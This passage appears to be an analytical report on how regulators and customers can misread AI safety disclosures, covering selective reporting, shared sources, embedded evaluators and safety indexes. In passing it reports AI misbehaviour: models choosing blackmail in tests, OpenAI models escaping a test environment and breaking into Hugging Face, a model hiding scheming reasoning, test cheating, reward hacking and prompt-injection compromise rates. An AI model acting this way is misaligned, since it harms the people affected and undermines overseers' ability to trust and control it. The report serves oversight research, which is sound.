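Stock markets involve bigger stakes than laboratory markets, but usually nobody can say what the right price was. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a partial exception, because investigators later established what went wrong. The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, while the New York Stock Exchange was open. Sutter's *The space shuttle and the stock market* lists four main contractors that investors could have blamed. Rockwell International made the shuttle and its engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters.

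In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) found that investors seemed to single out Thiokol almost immediately. Its shares lost nearly 12% that day, while those of the other three companies lost roughly 2% to 3%. An expert panel took several months to establish that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed. If the share price did reflect scattered knowledge about the boosters, this would be a striking example of what Hayek had in mind.

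But Thiokol's shares may have fallen further because it had more to lose. Information Transfer Economics' *efficient markets and challenger* (2016), a blog post sceptical of the story, points out that Thiokol got about twice as much revenue from the shuttle programme. If losses were proportional to that revenue, a fall of 3% would become one of 6%, still well short of 12%. But losses need not be proportional, because a company that depends heavily on one customer may also lose its credit or its other contracts.

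A separate study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, gives some support to both sides. It found that the general fall hurt only contractors with more than 5% of their revenue from NASA, so dependence mattered. It also found that within days the market had identified Thiokol as the company most likely to be affected. The most affected company is not necessarily the responsible one, although a company that investors believe responsible will usually be badly affected.

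The example may also have been chosen because it turned out well. Investors must often have punished the wrong company after an accident, but those cases make less memorable stories. We cannot tell from one success how often share prices indicate the cause of a disaster.

AI incidents would be harder to read from share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic are still preparing possible listings, and Google and Meta are so large that even a serious flaw in one model might have little effect on the company's value. Once more AI companies are listed, their shares might fall after an incident because investors expect lawsuits, stricter rules or lost customers. The fall could show which company is expected to lose money, but not how much harm its models might do to others. If victims could not recover their losses from the company, even a very dangerous model might barely affect its share price.

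### Which results carry over to AI disclosures

These experiments resemble AI most closely in that private tests cost money while published scores are free. A business with access to a respected safety score would plausibly do less testing of its own, as the students did. The effect is probably weaker for developers, because they also test to find faults they can fix.

The most important difference is how soon people learn the right answer. In the experiments they learned it after three or seven minutes, and Corgnet and colleagues' traders became better at reading prices over several rounds of such feedback. A reader who misjudges the chance of a rare AI catastrophe may get no feedback for years. A prediction market in such catastrophes would have the same problem, and a claim that pays out only after a disaster may be worthless if the disaster is bad enough.

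A market could work better for narrower questions that someone can settle quickly. For example, when Anthropic published its blackmail result in May 2025, people could have traded a claim that paid out if Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose blackmail more than half the time in a similar test. Anthropic's results would have settled the question within about a month. Each claim would have paid the same amount no matter who held it, as in the market design that worked. But some of Anthropic's staff would have known the answer first and could have profited from it or delayed publication.

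Laboratory markets can work with a dozen traders, so the small number of AI developers does not by itself rule out a useful market. But the traders in those experiments were students with overlapping clues, while each developer knows things nobody else does. The students were also anonymous enough to trade without revealing themselves. If a leading developer bet against its own model, others would want to know why, so it would have a strong reason not to.

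People with a stake in AI also have different payoffs. A release might be profitable for the developer, convenient for its customers and dangerous for everyone else. An outsider who sees a large company adopt a model therefore can't tell whether the company thinks the model is safe or merely useful. Traders in Plott and Sunder's single-certificate markets had a similar problem when their dividends differed, and prices did not reflect what they knew.

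In the laboratory, the experimenters also decided who received the signals and told everyone how accurate they were, so nobody could hide a bad signal or publish only the good ones. People still often combined their evidence poorly. Readers of system cards also have to allow for results that a developer chose not to publish.

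## Whether readers correct for selection, silence and shared sources

Readers can still be fairly well informed when a developer publishes only some of its results, provided they ask why the others are missing, how the developer chose which to publish, and whether several reports rest on a single test. Economists have studied all of these problems in laboratory experiments. Like the market experiments, these did not involve AI safety disclosures, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make than of how often a regulator or business customer would make them.

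### When a developer says nothing

Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether they do, using a simple game. A sender with private information could disclose it or keep quiet. A receiver then had to act without knowing what a silent sender was hiding.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour correctly on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. It seems they withheld information because they expected receivers not to suspect the reason.

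A made-up game shows why a little suspicion may not be enough to make senders disclose bad news. The sender holds a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can reveal it or stay silent but cannot lie. The sender wants the receiver to guess high, and the receiver wants to guess correctly. If receivers guess 3 when they hear nothing, senders holding 1 or 2 stay silent, and the hidden numbers average 1.5. More cautious receivers might guess 2.5, which is closer to that average, but the same senders still gain by staying silent. A sender holding 2 has a reason to speak only when the guess falls below 2.

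AI customers rarely get the feedback that would teach them to assume the worst when a developer withholds information. Robert Forsythe and colleagues found in 1989 that buyers in laboratory auctions came to assume the worst, but over repeated rounds that gave them a chance to learn. Someone who buys a model without a system card may never find out what the missing tests would have shown.

GPT-4.1 is a partial exception. OpenAI released it without a system card, and Anthropic's tests later gave customers good reason to worry about it. But OpenAI had given another reason for leaving the card out, so this is weak evidence that silent developers are usually hiding something bad.

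*Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments in which sellers often disclosed selectively and buyers bid sceptically, though not sceptically enough. When sellers competed, they disclosed more, but buyers became more naive, which cancelled out the benefit. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change buyers' behaviour.

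The two effects can cancel out. In an invented example, 40% of sellers stay silent and buyers overrate each of them by 10 points, so the average error across all sellers is 4 points. If competition reduces the silent share to 25% but buyers now overrate silent sellers by 16 points, the average error is still 4 points.

Sheth (2021) found in *Disclosure of information under competition* that competition again increased disclosure, and this time receivers ended up better off. Their guesses about undisclosed information were no better than without competition, so they benefited only because they had less to guess. Rivalry did not make people more suspicious of silence in either experiment. An AI customer may similarly assume that Anthropic would have exposed anything OpenAI was hiding, even when the missing information concerns a model that Anthropic cannot test.

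Real disclosures also cover many risks at once. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, point out that most earlier experiments gave receivers only one attribute to consider, and that receivers were too optimistic about it when senders withheld it. Receivers in such a game can easily notice that the attribute was withheld, but readers would probably find it much harder to notice that a 300-page system card omits a test of one capability.

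### When a developer picks its best result

An accurate result can still mislead because of how the developer chose it. Suppose a developer runs five equally good tests of a model's safety and publishes only the most favourable result. If the tests' random errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution with an average of zero, the published result will overstate the model's safety by an average of 1.16 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error.

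For the largest of the five errors to be near some value *x*, one error has to be near *x* and the other four below it. This gives a density of 5φ(*x*)Φ(*x*)⁴, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single error is below *x*. Averaging *x* over this density gives 1.16. The bias grows as a developer runs more tests, but more and more slowly.

| Number of tests run | Expected bias of the best result, in standard deviations | Bias in points, if the standard deviation is 4 points |
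|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 |

A reader who knows that the developer ran five tests can subtract 1.16 from the published result. The corrected figure has a standard deviation of about 0.67, so it is more accurate than a single unselected test. Publishing only the best result therefore misleads readers mainly when they don't know how many tests the developer ran.

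The problem is worse for tests that produce only a warning or a clean result. If a developer runs five of the earlier tests, each right 70% of the time, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one clean result when the class of model is dangerous and a 99.8% chance when the class is safe. If the developer publishes one clean result whenever it has one, that result should raise a reader's confidence that the class is safe only from 50% to 55%. A reader who thinks it was the only test will be 70% confident.

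Enke (2020) studied how people handle selected information in *What You See Is All There Is*. He was interested in news sources that choose what to pass on according to what their audience already believes. Many participants averaged only the information they saw and used the result as their estimate of the whole. For example, six test scores of 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 average 75, but a reader who sees only the top three and follows this rule will estimate 90.

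In a 2017 draft of the paper, Enke reported that some participants corrected fully for what they could not see, while many others ignored it completely. A developer therefore can't assume that all readers will discount its results by a moderate amount. If readers of system cards divide in the same way, the same published score will leave some well informed and others badly misled.

People also neglect selection when they learn from other people's successes. In Barron, Huck and Jehiel's *Everyday Econometricians* (2024), participants in an investment game could learn from others' outcomes, and they showed strong selection neglect. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if skilled investors avoid bad projects, because the outcomes others see then come from an unusually good sample. Similarly, if developers are good at holding back dangerous models,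 the record of released models will be weak evidence about the ones they use only internally.

Developers can select which versions of a model to report, as well as which tests. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The website's operators disputed much of the analysis and said that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing. They had already announced policy changes in April 2025, after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters.

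Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not safety, but a developer could choose between versions by their safety scores in the same way. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be too high by about 2 standard deviations of the measurement error. Real versions differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the versions' true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average version will disappear in a second test. Testing the released version again would remove most of this bias.

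A developer may also choose when to invite scrutiny. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss assessments in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to employees'. They warn that developers who can arrange these one at a time may be more willing to do so when they expect favourable findings. A reader could then get too favourable an impression of the company even if every review was honest and competent.

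### When several reports rest on one test

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people correct for shared sources. Participants estimated an unknown number from several computer-generated signals. In one version, the signals were independent. In another, participants saw one signal directly, and each of the other messages was the average of that signal and a new one.

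For example, suppose the four original signals are 80, 40, 40 and 40, which average 50. Some participants see the first signal directly and receive the messages 80, 60, 60 and 60. These messages average 65 because the first signal is part of every one. A careful participant can recover each hidden signal by doubling 60 and subtracting 80.

Many participants failed to correct for this double-counting, although most could do the arithmetic. They did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the independent signals behind the messages, so readers may need only a clear account of which reports share a source. But the participants knew how the messages were produced, whereas someone reading about AI often has to trace each report to its source.

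In the earlier pooling example, three independent warnings justified 93% confidence that a class of model is dangerous. If all three reports repeat one test, they justify only 70%. Readers often don't know whether the reports are independent or repeat one test. The table shows how confident a reader should be after three warnings, given the initial chance that they would all come from one test.

| Initial chance that all three reports repeat one test | Justified confidence that the class is dangerous |
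|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 70% |

Even a small suspicion that reports share a source matters, because agreement between them makes a shared source more likely. Three independent tests all agree only 37% of the time, while three copies of one test always do. Three identical results therefore raise an initial 20% chance of copying to 40%.

Mistaking repeated reports of one result for independent results is more dangerous when the reports are reassuring. Three independent clean results would reduce the probability of danger from 50% to 7%, but three reports of one clean result reduce it only to 30%. A regulator that made this mistake would estimate the risk at less than a quarter of what it is.

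Reports on AI systems can share a weakness even if different organisations write them. Charnock and colleagues note that developers use their own models extensively to grade other models, and that these graders can be systematically biased or open to deception. If a developer's tests for deception, sabotage and harmful advice all use the same grader, one blind spot could make all three results look too good. Similarly, twenty news articles about one system card add no new tests, but a reader who sees all twenty may well feel more certain.

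### How well system cards support their conclusions

Readers can have a complete list of results and still not know what to conclude from them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He mainly complained that the companies usually did not explain why their results implied safety, especially for biological and cyber risks. The models often seemed to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and a reader could not tell what score would have changed the company's conclusion. He also thought the companies were underestimating what their models could do because they were not getting the best performance out of them in testing.

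Readers can't check a company's conclusion unless they know what test result would have overturned it. They can know this if the company sets a threshold before testing and says what it will do if a model crosses it. A company that decides what counts as dangerous only after seeing the score can reach almost any conclusion from the same test.

Wan and colleagues found similar problems across the industry later that year. None of the 13 companies they scored adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has seen the answers may look more capable than it is or, on a safety test, better behaved, as Claude did after Anthropic trained it on examples close to the blackmail test.

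Research published in 2026 gives readers further reasons to be careful with results from a finished model. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research showing that signs of scheming can increase during training and later disappear, because the model no longer states its reasoning or has learned to phrase it innocently. A test of the released version could then miss behaviour that was visible earlier. In another study they cite, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested.

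Anthropic has also provided an unusually direct check on its own methods. Its automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, which had a strong tendency to seek rewards. Yet the model was very willing to join a simulated version of a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is only one model, but it shows that a model can pass such tests and still behave dangerously. Anthropic also acknowledges that its reviews missed some training environments that could encourage bad behaviour, and that it has not measured how effective the review process is.

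System cards are still useful, but these findings weaken claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability or tendency. Such claims depend on how hard the testers looked and whether their methods would have found it.

### Registering tests and reporting them in full

A developer could register its tests before running them, as Corgnet and colleagues did for their replication of the market experiment. The register would list the tests, the model versions and the scoring rules, so readers could see whether the developer had published everything. A reader who sees one result but knows of four others can correct for selection or ask for the missing results. A scoring rule fixed in advance would also have settled how METR should count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

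Registering planned tests in advance is harder for AI than for a laboratory experiment. A public description of a test could help a developer train for it or show an attacker what to try. Evaluators also need freedom to pursue unexpected results. They could give the list of planned tests in confidence to a government institute or outside evaluator, and publish only the number of tests until the list was safe to release. They could report unplanned tests separately and label them as unplanned.

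The greater weakness is that a developer could run a test privately and decide whether to register it only after seeing the result. Somebody with access to the company's records would have to check for this, so registration would work best alongside continuing outside scrutiny.

Reporting standards could require developers to state how many tests and versions they tried, which results they withheld and why, and whether the same model graded several tests. The experiments suggest that where they put this information matters. If readers rely on what is in front of them, a note that a developer withheld three of its 20 cyber tests may do little good on page 280, but would be much harder to overlook beside the headline result.

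Standards can't make a poor test informative, and a developer could meet every requirement by publishing a long list that few people understand. Standards would probably help specialists most, and specialists could then warn everyone else, as long as the different warnings don't all come from the same specialist.

### What embedded evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators can fill in what a developer leaves out only if they can see it and are free to report it. In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems, at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about and so could not have reported. One was a bug that left part of the agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within a day.

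Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what the public learns from such an assessment:

- **Nothing.** The evaluators report privately, and the public may not even know that they visited. This can help the developer fix problems but gives readers no new evidence.
- **A statement that the assessment took place.** It names the developer and gives the purpose and dates, without any findings. Readers may wrongly take this as a sign that all was well.
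- **A summary report.** This gives the main findings, recommendations and limits on access, but readers cannot examine the evidence.
- **A detailed report.** This adds the methods, supporting evidence and unresolved questions. It takes more work and creates a greater risk of exposing vulnerabilities or trade secrets.

An agreement for either kind of report can include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public still learns that the assessment happened. This may persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it brings back the problem of silence. If 30% of assessments find something serious, and developers block all of those plus 10% of the others for legitimate reasons, then 81% of the blocked reports contain a serious finding. A fully rational reader would be alarmed to learn only that an assessment took place, but the behavior of receivers in Jin and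 colleagues' experiment suggests that many real readers would not be.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and make narrowly defined redactions, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. This disclosure is particularly useful because readers might not otherwise notice that something was missing or know how much it mattered.

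Earlier assessments fell short of this. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI agreed to extend their work from two days to six so that they could address gaps in earlier drafts. They still could not query the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant infrastructure data, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. Their report explained its limits and the significance of the redactions. METR's wider report on risks at four developers needed no company's approval, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

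In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators with continuing access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment. Amodei proposed allowing redactions of information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not of findings just because they were unfavourable. This distinction could be difficult to apply, because almost any serious safety problem is commercially sensitive for a company preparing to sell shares, and a developer could describe an embarrassing finding as a trade secret.

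Anthropic's October agreement with METR, which gives the company no veto over findings on risks and incidents, comes close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. The requirement that evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access get approval before publishing works like an exit clause. OpenAI's November programme is also stronger than the usual testing contract, but its value to readers will depend on how broadly OpenAI defines the confidential material it can remove.

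Continuing access also limits a developer's ability to choose when to invite scrutiny. American regulators already use it in other industries, stationing at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and keeping a permanent presence at the largest banks. But evaluators may become too close to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having non-embedded colleagues review their findings, and making them wait before they can take a job at the developer.

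However, rotating staff within one organisation would not make its reports independent of each other. METR has examined internal agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups have the skill to do so. Readers would therefore learn more from a second organisation using different methods than from another favourable report by METR.

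## Whether published safety scores can be compared

A customer who has no time to read several 300-page system cards can look up a safety score instead. By the end of 2026, at least four public schemes offered one. The schemes rate different things, so a company can do well in one for reasons that don't affect its score in another.

### What the four schemes measure

The Future of Life Institute's index, whose latest edition is from summer 2026, grades companies on a range of safety practices, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues grades companies only on what they disclose. About a third of its items concern what goes into building a model, such as training data, computing power and energy, so a company can earn many of the points without revealing anything about how dangerous its models are.

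SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored companies' written safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The newest scheme tests how models respond to requests instead of assessing company documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future*.

| Scheme | What it rates | Who supplies the evidence | How the evidence becomes a number |
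|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of 9 companies | Mostly the companies, through public documents and a survey, plus benchmark results and news reports | Outside reviewers give letter grades in six domains, and the institute averages them |
| Wan and colleagues | Openness of 13 companies | Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six | Points out of 100 for adequate disclosures |
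| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Written safety policies of 12 companies | The companies, through the policies alone | Researchers mark 65 criteria from 0% to 100% and take a weighted average |
| Artificial Analysis | Responses of 56 models | Artificial Analysis, by running five sets of tests | A weighted average of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered |

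SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so it expected low marks. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. But the researchers scored whether a policy described a process, not how good the process was, so a company could earn credit for setting a danger threshold that was far too high.

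### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, and then averaged the six domain scores.

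The table sets the results beside those from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, in December 2025.

| Company | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
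| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F | No |

Small differences in this table mean very little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the institute still calls it a C+ in its discussion of the results. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba a grade one step higher (0.3 points), Alibaba's overall score, averaged over the three reviewers and then six domains, would have risen by about 0.017, and the two companies would have swapped places. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

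The overall score also weights every domain equally, which many readers would not do. A company that went from a D to a B in information sharing would gain 0.33 points overall, the same as it would for going from a D to a B in existential safety. The reviewers judged the industry weakest in existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing. A regulator worried about catastrophe should probably look at the domain grades and ignore the average.

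The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence that they would otherwise lack. But companies with something good to report may be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't show how much answering raised their grades. For the first time, xAI didn't answer, and it fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used its Grok models to produce sexual images of minors.

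The index doesn't cover the summer's incidents, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The next edition can take them into account, but the grades might not change much, because major incidents are one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the nine equally, a company that fell from a B to an F on incidents would lose 3/54 of a point overall, or less than 0.06. Reviewers can give a serious incident far more weight, but readers can't know in advance whether they will.

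News coverage can also get the ranking wrong. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an agency report, swapped two developers' places, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

### Whether the rankings agree

Nine developers appear in at least two of the three schemes that rank companies. Artificial Analysis ranks models, and one company may have several models with very different scores.

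| Developer | AI Safety Index (of 9) | Transparency index (of 13) | Safety policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Google | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 10 | Not included |
| xAI | 7 | 12 (tied) | 8 (tied) |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | Not included |
| Mistral | 9 | 11 | Not included |
| Amazon | Not included | 6 | 6 (tied) |

For the transparency column, we assume that Wan and colleagues list the companies in each group from highest score to lowest, as they appear to.

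A standard measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, rank the *n* developers that two schemes share, take the difference *d* between each developer's two ranks, and compute

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's assessment rank their five shared developers in the same order, except that Google and Meta swap third and fourth place. Σ*d*² is therefore 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The correlation is 0.79 between the AI Safety Index and the transparency index, which share eight developers, and 0.54 between the transparency index and SaferAI's assessment, which share six. Two random rankings of six companies would agree at least that well about 15% of the time.

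These correlations are fragile because each depends on so few companies. SaferAI published its assessment in December 2025, the same month as the previous edition of the AI Safety Index, which ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth. Using that edition instead lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.7. Most of the disagreement between the transparency index and the AI Safety Index comes from DeepSeek, which ranks fourth for openness and seventh for safety among the eight developers that both indexes cover. Without DeepSeek, the correlation rises from 0.79 to 0.93. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, which greatly lowers its score in the AI Safety Index, but it can still earn points in the transparency index for being open about other things.

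Other differences can also be explained. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% because Meta committed more explicitly to modelling how a catastrophe might happen, while Google relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also considers research and testing, where Google did better. Amazon is well behind OpenAI on its safety policy but ahead on openness, perhaps because Amazon sells mainly to businesses, and such companies tended to be more open.

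The schemes are also not independent of each other. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers did the grading. Its current harms domain uses results from HELM Safety, a set of tests run at Stanford University, and three of the HELM Safety researchers also worked on the transparency index. Anthropic's position near the top of all three rankings is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the rankings were independent.

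Two schemes may rank companies in the same order but rate the top company very differently. SaferAI gave Anthropic's safety policy 34%, a failing mark in most schools, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave a later version a B-. The later version was weaker in one respect, because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. The reviewers seem to have judged companies partly against AI industry practice, despite instructions to use absolute standards, while SaferAI compared them with nuclear power and aviation.

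### When the same test is not the same

Developers who reported safety results mostly chose their own small selection of benchmarks, which made the results hard to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) noted that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that evaluations of leading models used only 12 of them as of March 2024. In response, Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

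Even scores published under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. HarmBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original version disguises the requests using 16 methods of attack, while the HELM version makes them directly and uses a different automatic judge. A model could therefore do well on the HELM version and badly on the original. The lab also marks the HELM version as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* reports the same about a benchmark for needless refusals. Both still contribute to the AI Safety Index. One of the index's reviewers described passing such benchmarks as clearing "basic functionality".

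Safety rankings can also change completely depending on the hazard tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some results from Gray Swan's tracker. In tests of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, two other Google models did best. Attackers compromised one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A single score for Google would therefore depend on which models and hazards were averaged. A business whose agents read emails from strangers should care most about prompt injection, but reward hacking may be the greater risk if its agents write software.

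### Refusing harmful requests without refusing everything

A test that counts only refusals would give the highest score to a useless model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis therefore also asks harmless questions on similar subjects and averages the two rates, giving refusals more weight. One of its five sets of tests builds on FORTRESS, by the AI company Scale Labs, which pairs requests that threaten public safety with benign ones.

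Which of two models gets the higher safety score can depend on how the score weights refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. Suppose Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 85% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. Model A scores higher only if refusing harmful requests gets much more weight.

| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B |
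|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5 | 90 |
| 60% | 85 | 89 |
| 80% | 90 | 87 |

The order reverses when refusals count for about 71% of the score. At 80%, a model that refused everything would still get 80 points, only 7 fewer than model B. A hospital that needs answers to medical questions and a company running a homework app for children would be right to weight the two rates differently, so the separate rates are more useful to them than the combined score.

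Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response is often a matter of judgement. These limits make the scoring easier to defend, but a high score covers much less than the word "safety" suggests. The index is also a poor guide to whether agents will misbehave on their own initiative, because it tests whether a model obeys a bad request. Artificial Analysis drew up the index's list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and with support from other companies, several of which make AI models.

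### Mistral's objection and the problem of open models

Mistral, the French developer that came last in the AI Safety Index, publishes many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company said the institute behind the index had designed its criteria for closed models. Mistral argued that businesses using an open-weight model decide how to set it up and can build whatever safety controls they need. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that he had expected more from a European company, and that Mistral had not even answered the survey despite many requests.

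Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once customers have their own copy. But Mistral got an F in five of the six domains and a D- in the other. Publishing a model's weights doesn't prevent a company from protecting whistleblowers or testing for dangerous capabilities. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Z.ai and Alibaba also publish many open-weight models, and both ranked above xAI.

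Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their makers' services, including any filters the makers run alongside the model. It ran open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful material. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model each refuse 80% of harmful requests unaided, and a classifier on the closed model's service catches three-quarters of the rest. The closed model would score 95% and the open-weight model 80%, although the models themselves are equally safe.

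Comparing open models without a classifier to closed models with their filters is fair for someone worried about criminals, because a criminal can run the open model without a classifier but has to get past the closed model's filters. For a business that would install its own classifier, the 15-point gap is misleading. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, defended testing open models as released by saying that a business hosting one wants to know that it behaves reasonably by default. That applies to businesses that don't add safeguards of their own. Testing each open model with and without a standard classifier could serve both kinds of customer.

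### Six successes in ten, against three in ten

Many tests of dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, so evaluators run them only a few times. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported results from a test that requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network. If one model succeeded in six of ten attempts at a test like this and another succeeded in three of ten, the difference could easily be luck.

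One model succeeded in six of its 10 attempts and the other in three. If the two were equally capable, a split of the nine successes at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5% before they call a difference real. With the same success rates, it would be 11% after 20 attempts each and just under 4% after 30.

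With ten attempts per model, the usual 95% range for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88% for the model that succeeded six times, and from about 7% to 65% for the one that succeeded three times. These ranges overlap too much to rank the models by this test alone. A high p-value doesn't show that the models are equally capable either, since ten attempts would often miss a real difference.

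The same results may still be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether such an attack is possible at all. Three complete successes show that it is possible on the simulated network, whichever model is better.

Repeating a test doesn't remove every error. An evaluator that runs the same 25 scenarios a hundred times each will have a precise score for those scenarios but still won't know how the model does on others. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the model that judges the replies, and variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A published score should come with a range that allows for all three. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) addresses a different problem by testing four models' safeguards under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to break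 each one.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This could bias every attempt in the same direction, so running more attempts would not remove the bias.

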